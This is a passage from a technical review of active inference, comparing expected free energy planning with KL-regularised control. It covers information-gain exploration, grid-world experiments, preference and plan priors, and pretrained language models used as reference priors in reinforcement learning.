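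Wei also assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. To subtract the bonus from the loss, the proof needs √(2x) to be no larger than x, which holds only from x = 2 upwards. An observation can't carry more information than its entropy, which is at most ln K for K possible observations. So 2 nats require at least eight possible observations, and even a perfect sensor with eight equally likely readings provides just 2.08. The agent must also be that uncertain again before every step, since it can't learn what it already knows. The cue in a T-maze provides 0.69 nats, and does so only once. Wei calls the assumption conservative and says that in many POMDPs the uncertainty falls to zero within a few steps, in which case all three agents behave much alike.

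Wei also assumes that ε is no larger for the agent with the bonus than for the agent without it, reasoning that the bonus should make the agent behave more like the optimal one. But that is much of what one would want a theorem to prove.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, total reward lies between −20 and 20, so two policies can differ by at most 40. Since C is at least 1 and I is at least 2, the two bounds are at least 1,520 and 1,440, too large to rule out any possible regret. A smaller upper bound on regret also wouldn't show that the regret itself is smaller. When there is nothing to guess, the agent with the bonus earns 0 and the agent without it earns 0.2. That example lies outside the theorem's assumptions, but the situation is ordinary.

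For sophisticated inference, Wei's conclusion is less favourable to the information-gain bonus. That scheme already plans with future observations, so its reward term matches the Bayes-optimal equation exactly, and the scheme differs from that equation only by adding information gain. Because information has a weight of 1/β relative to reward, the agent becomes Bayes-optimal as β goes to infinity. The optimality results of Da Costa and colleagues use the same limit, so they describe an agent that values information for its own sake only to break ties.

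### Three grid worlds

The most direct test of what the information terms add is *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, published by Nuijten and colleagues in June 2026. They used three standard grid worlds in which the agent had to infer the layout from noisy observations. Their agents correspond to the objectives in the paper's table of entropy terms, from marginal inference to full active inference. They also included an earlier active inference scheme that responds to ambiguity but has no novelty term.

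In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with two hidden holes, and one move in ten slips. It gets a sensor reading for every square, but the readings are less reliable for squares farther from the agent. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfect.

RockSample has three rocks on a 4 × 4 grid, each equally likely to be good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 2, sampling a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. Checking a rock takes a step and gives one reading, which is always right at the rock and right 75% of the time from two squares away.

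In Wumpus World, four pits, a monster and some gold are hidden from the agent. The agent senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster, but can't tell which neighbouring square either comes from. It is also unsure of its own position. A scan makes these signals clearer, but only for one step.

Each agent played 1,000 episodes in each world.

| Agent | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
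|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Active inference without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The gaps between full active inference and reward planning are far larger than sampling error. In Wumpus World, for example, the 95% confidence intervals are 37.7 to 43.7% for full active inference and 4.1 to 6.9% for reward planning.

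The results also show that the ambiguity and novelty terms have different effects. In Frozen Lake, a scan permanently improves the sensors, so an agent that only penalises noisy observations will still scan, and the scheme without novelty does as well as the full one. In RockSample, a check doesn't change the sensors and is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. Without the novelty term, no agent ever collected a good rock there. The 24% for risk-minimising planning in Wumpus World is harder to interpret, because in separate tests its planning procedure converged in at most 40% of runs there.

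In RockSample, on average 1.5 of the three rocks are good, so an agent that knew their quality would earn an average of 1.5 × 2 for the rocks and 1 for leaving, or 4.0 in total. The active inference agent, which did best, scored 4.01, matching this optimum with the excess due to chance. It took 8.6 steps on average, compared with 3 for the others, but neither checking rocks nor taking longer reduces the reward, so an agent can't lose reward in this task by checking too much.

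The reward planner earned 1.00 because, while planning, it holds its beliefs about the rocks fixed and lets its actions depend only on its location. Sampling an unknown rock then has an average reward of −0.5 and checking one adds nothing, so leaving at once looks best. A reward planner that could include "sample if the reading is good" in its plans would calculate that checking a rock on the spot adds 1 on average (half of 2), so it would check all three without an information bonus.

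The experiment thus compares the first two rows of the earlier table, fixed plans with and without a bonus. The agents react to their location, but they can't plan to react to what they learn about the layout. The third row is missing because none of the five agents is a Bayes-optimal POMDP solver. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons about an algorithm for solving POMDPs, and this version has only 16 positions and eight combinations of rock quality. A Bayes-optimal solver would also show whether 40.7% in Wumpus World is close to the best possible result in 16 steps with those sensors, or well short of it.

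In an earlier experiment, Nuijten and colleagues tested their epistemic priors in a grid world with a key and a locked door, where the agent had no special reason to investigate. It saw only the nine squares around it, but came across the key and door as it moved about. Active inference and reward planning both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, and marginal inference in 4%. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the epistemic priors neither helped nor hindered, but the priors did slow the agent slightly, from an average of 27.3 steps to 30.7.

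### Other ways to explore

Exact Bayes-optimal planning usually takes too much computation, so the practical alternatives to active inference are other approximations. Wei reviews several. One of the simplest, QMDP, calculates what each action would be worth in every state if the state were visible, and averages these values over the current belief. It never gives up reward to gain information, because it assumes that the state will become visible at the next step. An open-loop planner ignores the cue for the opposite reason, since it assumes that it will never learn anything. *Dual-mode* methods switch between two kinds of behaviour, for example pursuing reward when the belief is fairly certain and reducing uncertainty when it isn't. *Information-directed sampling* relates information to regret through their ratio, which gives the designer a way to assess how much reward a nat of information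 is worth.

*Active sensing* adds a reward for being certain after the observation. This is similar to rewarding information gain but can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a robot knows which of four squares it is on. It can stay there, or spin until it has lost track of its position and then read the number on the floor. It ends up equally certain either way, so active sensing rewards both options equally. But reading the number after spinning gains ln 4 = 1.39 nats of information, so an active inference agent with no other preferences would choose to spin. Wei traces the difference to the shape of the two rewards. The reward for certainty is convex in the belief, like the value of an ordinary POMDP, while information gain is concave, so it is highest when the agent is unsure.

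Another approach explores to reduce uncertainty about the value function, which gives the expected reward from each state. Nuijten and colleagues contrast their agent with two papers that take this approach, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* and *Probabilistic inference in reinforcement learning done right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023). Both treat exploration as inference about values, whereas active inference seeks information about the model's parameters. This difference changes behaviour in the example with nothing to guess, where the hidden setting doesn't affect any reward. An agent uncertain only about values has nothing to learn from the cue, so it collects the 0.2.

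## How do the priors shape the policy?

Two priors affect what an active inference agent does: the preference prior C over outcomes and the plan prior E over action sequences. A KL-regularised controller has a reference policy π₀ over the actions in each state or, if it can set transition probabilities directly, the passive dynamics p. The same change in the numbers can have quite different effects depending on which prior a designer puts it into. (The epistemic priors of Nuijten and colleagues are a special case, because they change with the agent's own beliefs.)

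### What each prior changes

The preference prior determines which outcomes the agent pursues. If a designer doubles the probability of one outcome relative to the others, a plan that is certain to reach it gains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats over plans that avoid it.

The plan prior changes how readily the agent acts on the plans' scores, but not the scores themselves. Suppose this prior, the agent's habit, favours an old plan over a new one by nine to one, and the new plan scores one nat better. The agent still follows the old plan 77% of the time. Raising the parameter that multiplies expected free energy inside the softmax from 1 to 3 reduces the old plan's share to 31%, because that parameter does not multiply the habit.

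A longer horizon affects a plan prior and a reference policy differently, because a plan prior counts once per plan and a reference policy counts at every step. Suppose a new action is better than the old one by 0.5 nats at every step. If the agent chooses between "old throughout" and "new throughout", and its plan prior favours the old plan by nine to one, it picks the new plan 23% of the time over two steps and 94% of the time over ten, because the advantage adds up while the prior stays fixed. If a reference policy instead favours the old action by nine to one at each step, with a temperature λ of 1, the agent takes the new action 15% of the time, whatever the horizon.

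In KL control, the passive dynamics act as a prior over transitions and also describe how the world evolves without control. If a designer lowers the passive probability of a transition, the KL controller makes that transition less often and incurs a larger KL penalty when it does. But if the designer gets the passive dynamics wrong, the controller will also mispredict what happens when it does nothing. A reference policy can't be wrong in this way, since it only sets default probabilities for the agent's actions.

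### Constants, factors and zeros

Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimal policy for a single choice y with a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] = r(y)/λ − constant,

and adding k to every reward just raises the constant by k/λ. The preference prior works the same way, because C ∝ e^(βr) has to sum to one. Wei assumes that the rewards already satisfy this without any rescaling. The assumption costs nothing in that setting, since subtracting a constant from the rewards achieves it.

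The constant must be the same for every trajectory, though. In the corridor, the robot loses one unit per step until it docks. Adding one unit to each of those steps would remove the penalty for wandering, and a KL controller would then follow its passive random walk.

Multiplying the rewards changes behaviour. Doubling them turns preference odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, as halving the temperature would. This is why the active inference agent stopped favouring the earlier gamble once β was high enough.

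No reward, however large, can make an agent choose something that has zero probability under its reference, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the same limit for language models. Enough reward can overcome a small nonzero probability, and each tenfold reduction in that probability requires another 2.3λ units of reward to offset.

If the preference prior gives an outcome zero probability, any plan that could lead to that outcome has infinite risk, and the agent cannot rank its plans if all of them could lead to it. A designer who wants to forbid an action should therefore put the zero in the plan prior or the reference policy instead.

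### Matching and maximising

Suppose an agent can set the chance u of reaching a good state anywhere from 0 to 1, and its preference prior gives the good state a probability of 0.8. Its risk is

u ln (u / 0.8) + (1 − u) ln ((1 − u) / 0.2),

which is zero at u = 0.8. The agent stops there, while a reward maximiser goes to 1. At u = 1 the risk is 0.223, exactly the same as at u = 0.5. An active inference agent that has to choose between a sure success and a coin toss is therefore indifferent.

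At β = 1, a preference of 0.8 for the good state is equivalent to a reward advantage of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for that state. The table compares how different agents act given that reward, depending on how likely the good state is without control. The KL controller has a temperature of 1.

| Chance without control | Matching the preference prior | KL control | Maximising reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1 |
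| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |

The KL controller always moves towards the good state but stays close to what would have happened without control. In the last row, the matching agent acts to make the good state *less* likely, because its score can be better for an 80% chance of success than for a 95% chance.

The preference prior also constrains only the outcomes it covers. Two plans that lead to the same distribution over the outcomes in C, with equal ambiguity, score equally, even if their other effects on the surroundings differ. By contrast, a KL penalty on trajectories applies to every unusual step the agent takes, including steps the designer didn't anticipate.

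A high inverse temperature, β, removes a limit on how hard the matching agent pursues its goal. With the same rewards, the target rises from 0.80 at β = 1 to 0.94 at β = 2 and 0.999 at β = 5. Da Costa and colleagues take the limit in which all the preference falls on the trajectories with the highest reward, and matching becomes maximising. A designer might raise β only to make the agent more decisive and remove this limit on its behaviour unintentionally. KL control has the same weakness. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller in the first row reaches the good state more than 99.99% of the time.

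Some researchers now deliberately build matching into reinforcement learning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that trained agents tend to settle on very few outcomes because their objective is to maximise average reward. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The agent then reaches outcomes in proportion to their reward. Each update has to treat the divisor as a fixed number, since otherwise the probabilities cancel. With this objective, a KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse, and adding one only pulls the agent towards the reference.

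### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why an organism that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the organism's own model, which includes a preference for food, warmth and company, so an empty dark room is surprising to a hungry animal.

Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room, where it is certain to see darkness, or go to a kitchen, where it will find one of four foods with equal probability. Neither place has any ambiguity. The dark room is more predictable by ln 4 = 1.39 nats, but the agent's choice depends on the risk of each option.

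| Preference prior | Risk in the dark room | Risk in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness 0.04, each food 0.24 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| All five outcomes 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Darkness 0.90, each food 0.025 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

An agent with no preferences still leaves a dark room, because the risk term rewards it for unpredictable outcomes. Agents that plan by expected free energy are therefore not generally drawn to dark rooms. The objection that an agent would stay in a dark room applies more strongly to one that only makes its observations predictable.

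In the last row, the agent stays in the dark, which is the right choice by its own standard. The reply works for any animal whose priors already favour leaving, but it doesn't explain why the animal has those priors.

### Where do the priors come from?

Artificial agents lack the evolutionary history that may have given animals their preferences. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) lists ways designers have specified preferences instead. Most encode the reward that a reinforcement learning agent would receive, while others specify the task's goal or fit the preferences to expert demonstrations. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that this seems only to move the work of designing rewards elsewhere.

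In one experiment, an agent was meant to acquire its own preferences in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls unless it keeps flapping and has to steer between pipes. The agent never saw the game's score. It received a signal of 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it was not, and it used recent readings to estimate how often the signal was 1, which became its preference prior. If 19 of the last 20 readings were 1, another 1 would carry a surprise of 0.05 nats, and a 0 would carry 3.0 nats.

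At first the bird survived for roughly 19 to 62 steps by luck, which was long enough that the agent usually observed a 1. The agent then came to prefer what it usually observed, and this preference grew stronger as it flew better.

The experiment shows that a preference can grow out of experience, but the designers influenced that preference more than it may seem. They chose the signal, and since every game contains many 1s before it ends, the agent could hardly have learned to prefer 0. Ovalle and Lucas say it is unclear how to choose an artificial agent's internal signals. The game also rules out the dark room, because a bird that does nothing hits the ground. In a safer environment, an agent that learns to prefer whatever it usually observes could sit still, observe very little and come to prefer that. Ovalle and Lucas mention simulations on a grid of ice in which preferences that adjusted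 over time turned into habits.

Agents can also learn intermediate goals. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, built an agent for a maze task in which rodents have to visit four places in a fixed order. The places change between blocks of trials. A higher-level model learns the cycle of four abstract goals, which stays the same across blocks. A learned mapping links the current goal to a location, and this sets the preferences of a lower-level model that finds the way there. In a new block the agent has to relearn only the mapping. It did better than agents without the abstract cycle, including some trained on more data. The agent therefore learns the preferences that guide it around the maze, but it still relies on a reward from the experimenters to know that it has reached a goal.

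The remaining option is to infer the priors from behaviour, but behaviour in a single situation determines only the product of the prior and the exponentiated reward. In the earlier example, the KL controller had passive probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and costs of 2, 1 and 0, and it went to the three states with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Uniform passive probabilities with costs of 1.08, 0.59 and 0 produce the same behaviour. So does an agent with no costs that has a habit of going to the three states with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

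### Can a prior explain any behaviour?

Critics infer from this freedom in choosing priors that active inference can rationalise anything. The argument has a formal basis in the *complete class theorems*, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The theorems state that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of rules that are. Active inference researchers often cite a looser version of this result, that any behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs.

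Wald's theorem is narrower because it holds the losses fixed and excludes inadmissible rules. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time, and a person always guesses the opposite. Following the cue is better whichever answer is true, so no prior over the two answers makes the person's rule optimal. Active inference can still explain the rule, because it treats preferences as priors too, and the person might prefer to be wrong. The critics are right about active inference as a whole, and their point applies more fully to it than to the statistics it borrows from.

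Defenders of active inference mostly accept that some set of priors can fit almost any behaviour. They see active inference as a language for writing models, and say that only a particular model with particular priors is a hypothesis. Economists treat expected utility in much the same way, since some utility function fits almost any set of choices. The freedom to choose priors is part of the attraction in psychiatry, where researchers can describe a patient as reasoning well from unusual priors and then try to measure those priors.

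The answer is good as long as the researcher fixes the priors before the test. If the researcher assumes that a person has no habits in the task, they can infer the product of the inverse temperature β and the parameter that multiplies expected free energy inside the softmax from the person's choices between sure rewards.

A researcher can separate the two using choices between cues that don't affect the reward. The log odds of choosing a 90% cue over a 60% one are 0.348 times the softmax parameter, so the researcher can estimate that parameter from these choices, and then β from the parameter. The researcher can then test the model by predicting the person's choice between any other pair of cues. For example, the log odds of choosing a 75% cue over the 60% one should be 0.11 times the softmax parameter. If the researcher instead adjusts the preferences or habits after each result, no result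 can count against the model.

### Pretrained language models as priors

The most widely used reference prior is a pretrained language model, which gives a probability to every sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train such a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it earn reward, often from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The standard objective is the KL-regularised one described earlier, with a copy of the model as the reference policy. (Papers on language models usually write β for the temperature λ.)

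Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to the work of Kappen and Todorov. Their framework fits language models unusually closely because each token a model chooses fully determines the next state, so choosing actions is the same as choosing transitions. The reference model therefore serves as the passive dynamics.

The Bayesian reading comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), in which the reference model is the prior, e^(r/λ) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The paper also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, if the target is the original model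 without its offensive responses, a developer can train towards it or discard offensive responses and sample again.

The temperature sets how strongly the model updates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong KL penalty keeps the update modest, while a very weak one leads the model to treat the reward as almost certainly true.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for language models, and that active inference and related theories suit them better because they treat the agent as a generative model. But the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto the highest-reward outputs under either description, and the collapse returns if the temperature λ, which sets the penalty's weight, is low enough. They also note that their account had yet to explain why, in experiments, expected reward rises during training roughly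 in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The account does predict this in a simple case. If rewards under the reference are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the posterior at temperature λ has an average reward higher by σ²/λ and a KL divergence of σ²/2λ², so the gain is σ√(2KL). This applies to training only if the model passes through something like these posteriors as it trains.

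*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory over many steps. The equivalence is exact only if the agent can produce any distribution over trajectories. If websites or users respond at random, the posterior also overstates the probability of favourable responses, which is the optimism that Levine had to remove.

### What happens when the penalty is small

Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives many different correct answers then earns the same reward as one that repeats a single correct answer. Dymetman shows that the KL penalty determines which of these policies is optimal. As the penalty's weight λ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct.

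In Dymetman's example, the reference policy gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. The optimal policy is correct 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches 0, its probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The correct responses keep the same proportions relative to one another throughout.

A real model can't represent every distribution, so a small λ can favour the wrong compromise. Dymetman compares a policy that is correct 93% of the time and close to the limiting distribution with one that is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. The second policy scores better on the KL objective once λ falls below about 0.064, because its gain of five percentage points in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for its lack of variety.

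GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect optimiser would lose variety. At a temperature of λ = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When two responses have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as under the reference policy, so a correct but unusual response stays unusual at every temperature.

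Dymetman values this second property because it preserves what the model learned in pretraining, while GX-Chen and colleagues treat it as a bias. Their remedy raises the reward of good responses that have low probability under the reference. To make the first response in Dymetman's example as probable as the second, the developer would add λ ln 2.2 to its reward. This removes the reference's influence on the relative probabilities of good responses but keeps it for the rest. Whether the remedy is an improvement depends on whether the pretrained model's relative probabilities for correct answers are worth keeping.

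### How developers use the penalty now

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains need KL penalties of different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better. In the mathematics experiments in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, removing the penalty made errors increase during training when reward came only at the end of a task. These models were trained from scratch, so the penalty held each update close to the policy that had just generated the data, not to a pretrained reference. The result therefore supports taking small steps rather than staying close to a pretrained model.

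*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such findings. A KL penalty preserves variety if the original model is already capable but holds the model back if it is weak, as one would expect of a prior. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty.

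*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with keeping the reference fixed. In its worst-case example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary gradient training first makes that response extremely rare, even though the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare during training. The example requires neither noisy data nor a complicated network.

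Huang and colleagues use a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy and keep resetting that reference to the latest policy. Rawlik and colleagues used the same idea in control in 2012. For a broad class of simplified models, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and training steps this method needs depends on how often the original model finds the best response. They relate the method to training recipes from DeepSeek and from Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

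If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, the penalty still limits each step but no longer keeps the final policy near the pretrained model. When each round reaches its optimum, n rounds at temperature λ give a policy proportional to the original reference times e^(nr/λ), exactly what one round at λ/n would give. Ten rounds at λ = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1, but in smaller, safer steps. In Bayesian terms, the model updates on the same evidence ten times. A developer who wants the final policy to stay near the pretrained model has to limit the number of rounds.

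A recent reference does not guarantee variety either. *ARMOR* (2026) set the reference to the best model so far and found that the penalty either made training unstable or held the model too close to the reference to improve. The KL divergence in this direction penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference, but it does not directly penalise the loss of likely ones. If a model keeps only responses that make up a tenth of the reference's probability, in the same relative proportions, its divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. At λ = 0.04, the penalty for discarding the other nine tenths is therefore only 0.09 units of reward.

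## What must the agent's generative model get right?

The agent's generative model can be false, except for its preference prior, which only encodes what the designer wants. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the model is correct. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) uses separate symbols for the probabilities in the agent's model, which the agent uses to plan, and those in the real environment, which determine what happens.

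*Active Inference* (2026), a paper about identifying agency in AI systems, holds that having a model matters more than having a correct one. Having a model may be enough to make something an agent, but how well the agent acts depends on which parts of its model are wrong.

| Assumption | What happens when it is false | Does ordinary model-based control share it? |
|---|---|---|
| States are Markov | The agent confuses situations that call for different actions | Yes |
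| The set of states is fixed and known | The agent becomes certain of a wrong candidate | Yes |
| Observation probabilities are correct | The agent is over- or underconfident and misjudges what information is worth | Yes, apart from the information term |
| The agent changes the dynamics only through its actions | The agent counts on luck | Only if it derives control from inference |
| Beliefs factorise across time | The agent loses correlations or becomes falsely certain | Only if it uses the same approximation |
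| Inference has converged | Free energy no longer measures how well the model fits | Yes, if inference is approximate |
| One model can both forecast and express goals | The agent misreads evidence in its own favour | No |

(The shared-channel condition of path integral control and the precise-agent assumption are missing because they belong to particular derivations.)

### States and transitions

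The Markov assumption fails when the state leaves out something that affects what happens next. Van de Maele and colleagues also tested their maze agent on a route that visits one place twice, in the order A, B, C, B. The next goal after B is C if the agent came from A, and A if it came from C. A model with a single state for B can only give each goal a probability of one half. The agent that learned this route had two states for B, so its state recorded where it had come from. Engineers use the same remedy in ordinary control, though it means there are more states to learn.

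In the standard scheme, the designer also fixes the number of hidden states in advance. Biehl and colleagues point out that the model's observations and actions have to match the real ones, but its hidden states don't. However, an agent can become confident in a false hypothesis if its model doesn't include the true one. Suppose an agent assumes that a cue is right either 60% or 90% of the time, when it is really right 75% of the time. If the agent can check whether each reading was right, the evidence favours 60% by an average of 0.04 nats per reading, and after 200 readings the odds are typically about 5,000 to one. The agent then expects to learn almost nothing more about the cue.

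The form of the transition probabilities can also be wrong. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent whose neural networks assume smooth motion with equal noise in every state. On a pole-balancing task with walls close to the cart, the agent failed with all six random seeds. Collisions accounted for 18% of the steps but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted velocity. The other methods also failed, so the difficulty isn't specific to active inference.

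The assumption of equal noise hides a problem specific to active inference. The planning objective rewards high entropy of the next state. When noise is equal everywhere, this entropy varies only with how much the agent still has to learn about the transitions. A more accurate model, in which some places are noisier than others, would also draw the agent towards the noisy places.

While planning, the agent keeps the transition probabilities of its model, as in Levine's remedy, so it doesn't count on luck.

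### A cue that is worse than the agent thinks

Two hidden values are equally likely at the start. An agent that believes a 60%-accurate cue is 90% accurate makes several related mistakes.

| | According to the agent's model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the indicated value after one reading | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected information gain from one reading | 0.368 | 0.020 |
| Probability that two readings agree | 0.82 | 0.52 |
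| Probability of the indicated value after two readings that agree | 0.988 | 0.692 |

The agent expects about 18 times as much information as the cue provides. It can't detect this error from its own beliefs, because each reading moves its belief by 0.368 nats, just as it expected. But the reading makes the belief less accurate. Without a reading, the agent's average surprise on learning the hidden value would be 0.693 nats. Using the reading correctly would lower this to 0.673, but using it with the wrong model raises the average to 0.984.

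Any controller that plans with beliefs would be overconfident after this reading. The active inference agent also gives up reward for information that the cue doesn't provide. It would choose this cue over a correctly modelled one that is right 75% of the time, because the 75% cue offers only 0.131 nats of information.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, measured how errors in the generative model affect an agent that plans recursively with expected free energy. In one task, the agent had to diagnose which of four conditions was present, using tests that were right 80% of the time. They compared it with an agent that planned equally far ahead but had no information term.

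| Accuracy the agent assumed | Active inference, success | Reward planning, success |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| 80% (correct) | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 87.9% |

An agent that overestimates the accuracy of its tests commits to a diagnosis too early. This error lowered the active inference agent's performance by 8.4 percentage points and the reward planner's by 1.1. These figures don't support Cooper and Velasquez's conclusion that the information term makes the agent more robust to a wrong model than pure reward maximisation. The active inference agent never did worse than the planner, but nearly all of its lead depended on an accurate model of the tests. In a simpler task with two doors and a hidden tiger, overestimating accuracy by ten points lowered each agent's performance by about 2.5 points.

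### Approximate beliefs

Many discrete agents use a separate belief for each time step and treat the steps as independent, as *Prior preferences in active inference agents* does. Suppose a robot knows that it can't move, and is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The exact belief over two time steps gives "left, left" and "right, right" a probability of ½ each. Two independent beliefs can't express this. If each is evenly split, together they give "left, right" a probability of ¼, which is impossible under the model, so the free energy is infinite. The lowest free energy they can reach is 0.69 nats, when both are certain of the same arbitrarily chosen side, whereas the exact belief has a free energy of zero. A filter that passes its belief from one step to the next through the transition probabilities avoids this false certainty.

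When inference stops early, free energy stays above the surprise. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) compares two models of a coin that landed heads four times in seven. The surprise is 7.7 nats under the first model and 5.3 under the second. If inference in the second model stopped while free energy was still 3 nats above the surprise, its free energy would be 8.3, and an agent comparing free energies would pick the first model, which is worse.

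De Vries sees this as an advantage, since a good model is of little use if the agent can't do inference with it in time. However, the gap between free energy and surprise measures error, not computing time, so a very slow method that reaches the exact posterior has no gap.

Planning can work even when the optimisation is unfinished. Nuijten and de Vries's agent takes only ten gradient steps before each action, when further steps could improve the objective by up to 4.3 nats more. It starts each plan from the previous one, so progress accumulates over the episode.

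### One model for forecasts and goals

An ordinary controller keeps its goals in a cost function, where they can't affect its forecasts. In Millidge and colleagues' account of active inference, the goals instead bias the generative model, so the agent has to interpret evidence with a distribution that its designer built to express desired outcomes.

In the earlier example, the robot's light comes on 90% of the time at the dock and 10% of the time elsewhere. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 that it is at the dock and the light stays off, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.04. But if the goal of being at the dock enters the model as a prior probability of 0.95, the same reading lowers it only to 0.68, and the robot may stop looking for the dock.

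If the bias affected only the starting belief, a second dark reading would lower the probability to 0.19. But goals usually apply at every time step. If the model predicts the dock with probability 0.95 at each new step, whatever came before, each dark reading lowers the belief only to 0.68.

The problem gets worse if the robot is also learning how reliable the light is. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of ten past readings for each place. It attributes most of the dark readings to the dock, and so learns that the light is often off there. By the tenth dark reading, it is 91% sure that it has docked and believes that the light at the dock is off about half the time, although the true figure is 10%.

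A biased model also makes prediction errors hard to interpret. A large error may mean that the model is wrong and the agent should learn, or that the agent hasn't reached its goal and should act. The agent can't tell which from the size of the error.

Millidge and colleagues present the case that biased perception is crucial to adaptive action. This fits embodied theories of cognition, in which perception and action form one continuous loop.

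The reflex agent, for example, moves only because its model is biased. If it predicts an elbow angle of 90 degrees, its sensors measure 70, and the prediction and measurement have equal precision, its best estimate is 80. With an unbiased model, it would estimate 70 and stay still. Moving the arm to 90 degrees corrects the bias, because the estimate then matches the real angle.

If something blocks the arm at 70 degrees, though, the estimate stays at 80. Bias is therefore fairly safe where action quickly makes the prediction true, as in holding a posture. It is much less safe for a robot that must decide whether to keep searching, since that decision should depend on evidence that the robot hasn't arrived.

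Most current planning agents avoid the conflict by keeping an accurate predictive model and adding the preferences only when they plan. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, for example, the preferences appear only in the risk term.

The agent in *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) predicts a robot's next position from its recent positions and motor commands, and learns the model's coefficients by Bayes' rule. To plan, it explicitly replaces the model's predicted distribution of the next observation with the preferred one. It doesn't update the coefficients while planning, so it can't learn from imagined successes as if it had observed them.

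In simulation, this agent reached its target later than a controller that used the same kind of model but minimised only effort and squared distance. It ended closer to the target and with a better model. Kouw and colleagues interpret its small early movements as caution. That caution probably comes from the preference prior, which has a variance of only 10⁻⁶, while the sensor noise alone has a variance of 10⁻³. The agent's score therefore penalises any action with an uncertain outcome. The information term has the opposite effect. The comparison controller ignores uncertainty.

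Nuijten and de Vries use the same separation with learned neural networks. They place preferences only on observations and give the agent its reward function, so it doesn't have to learn what it prefers.

Preferences still influence a separate predictive model indirectly, because they determine where the agent goes and what data it collects. In the grid world of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about the transitions. When preferences are kept separate from the predictive model, active inference requires much the same of that model as any other model-based method does. The model must also estimate its own uncertainty well, because the information terms depend on that estimate.

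### Learning the probabilities

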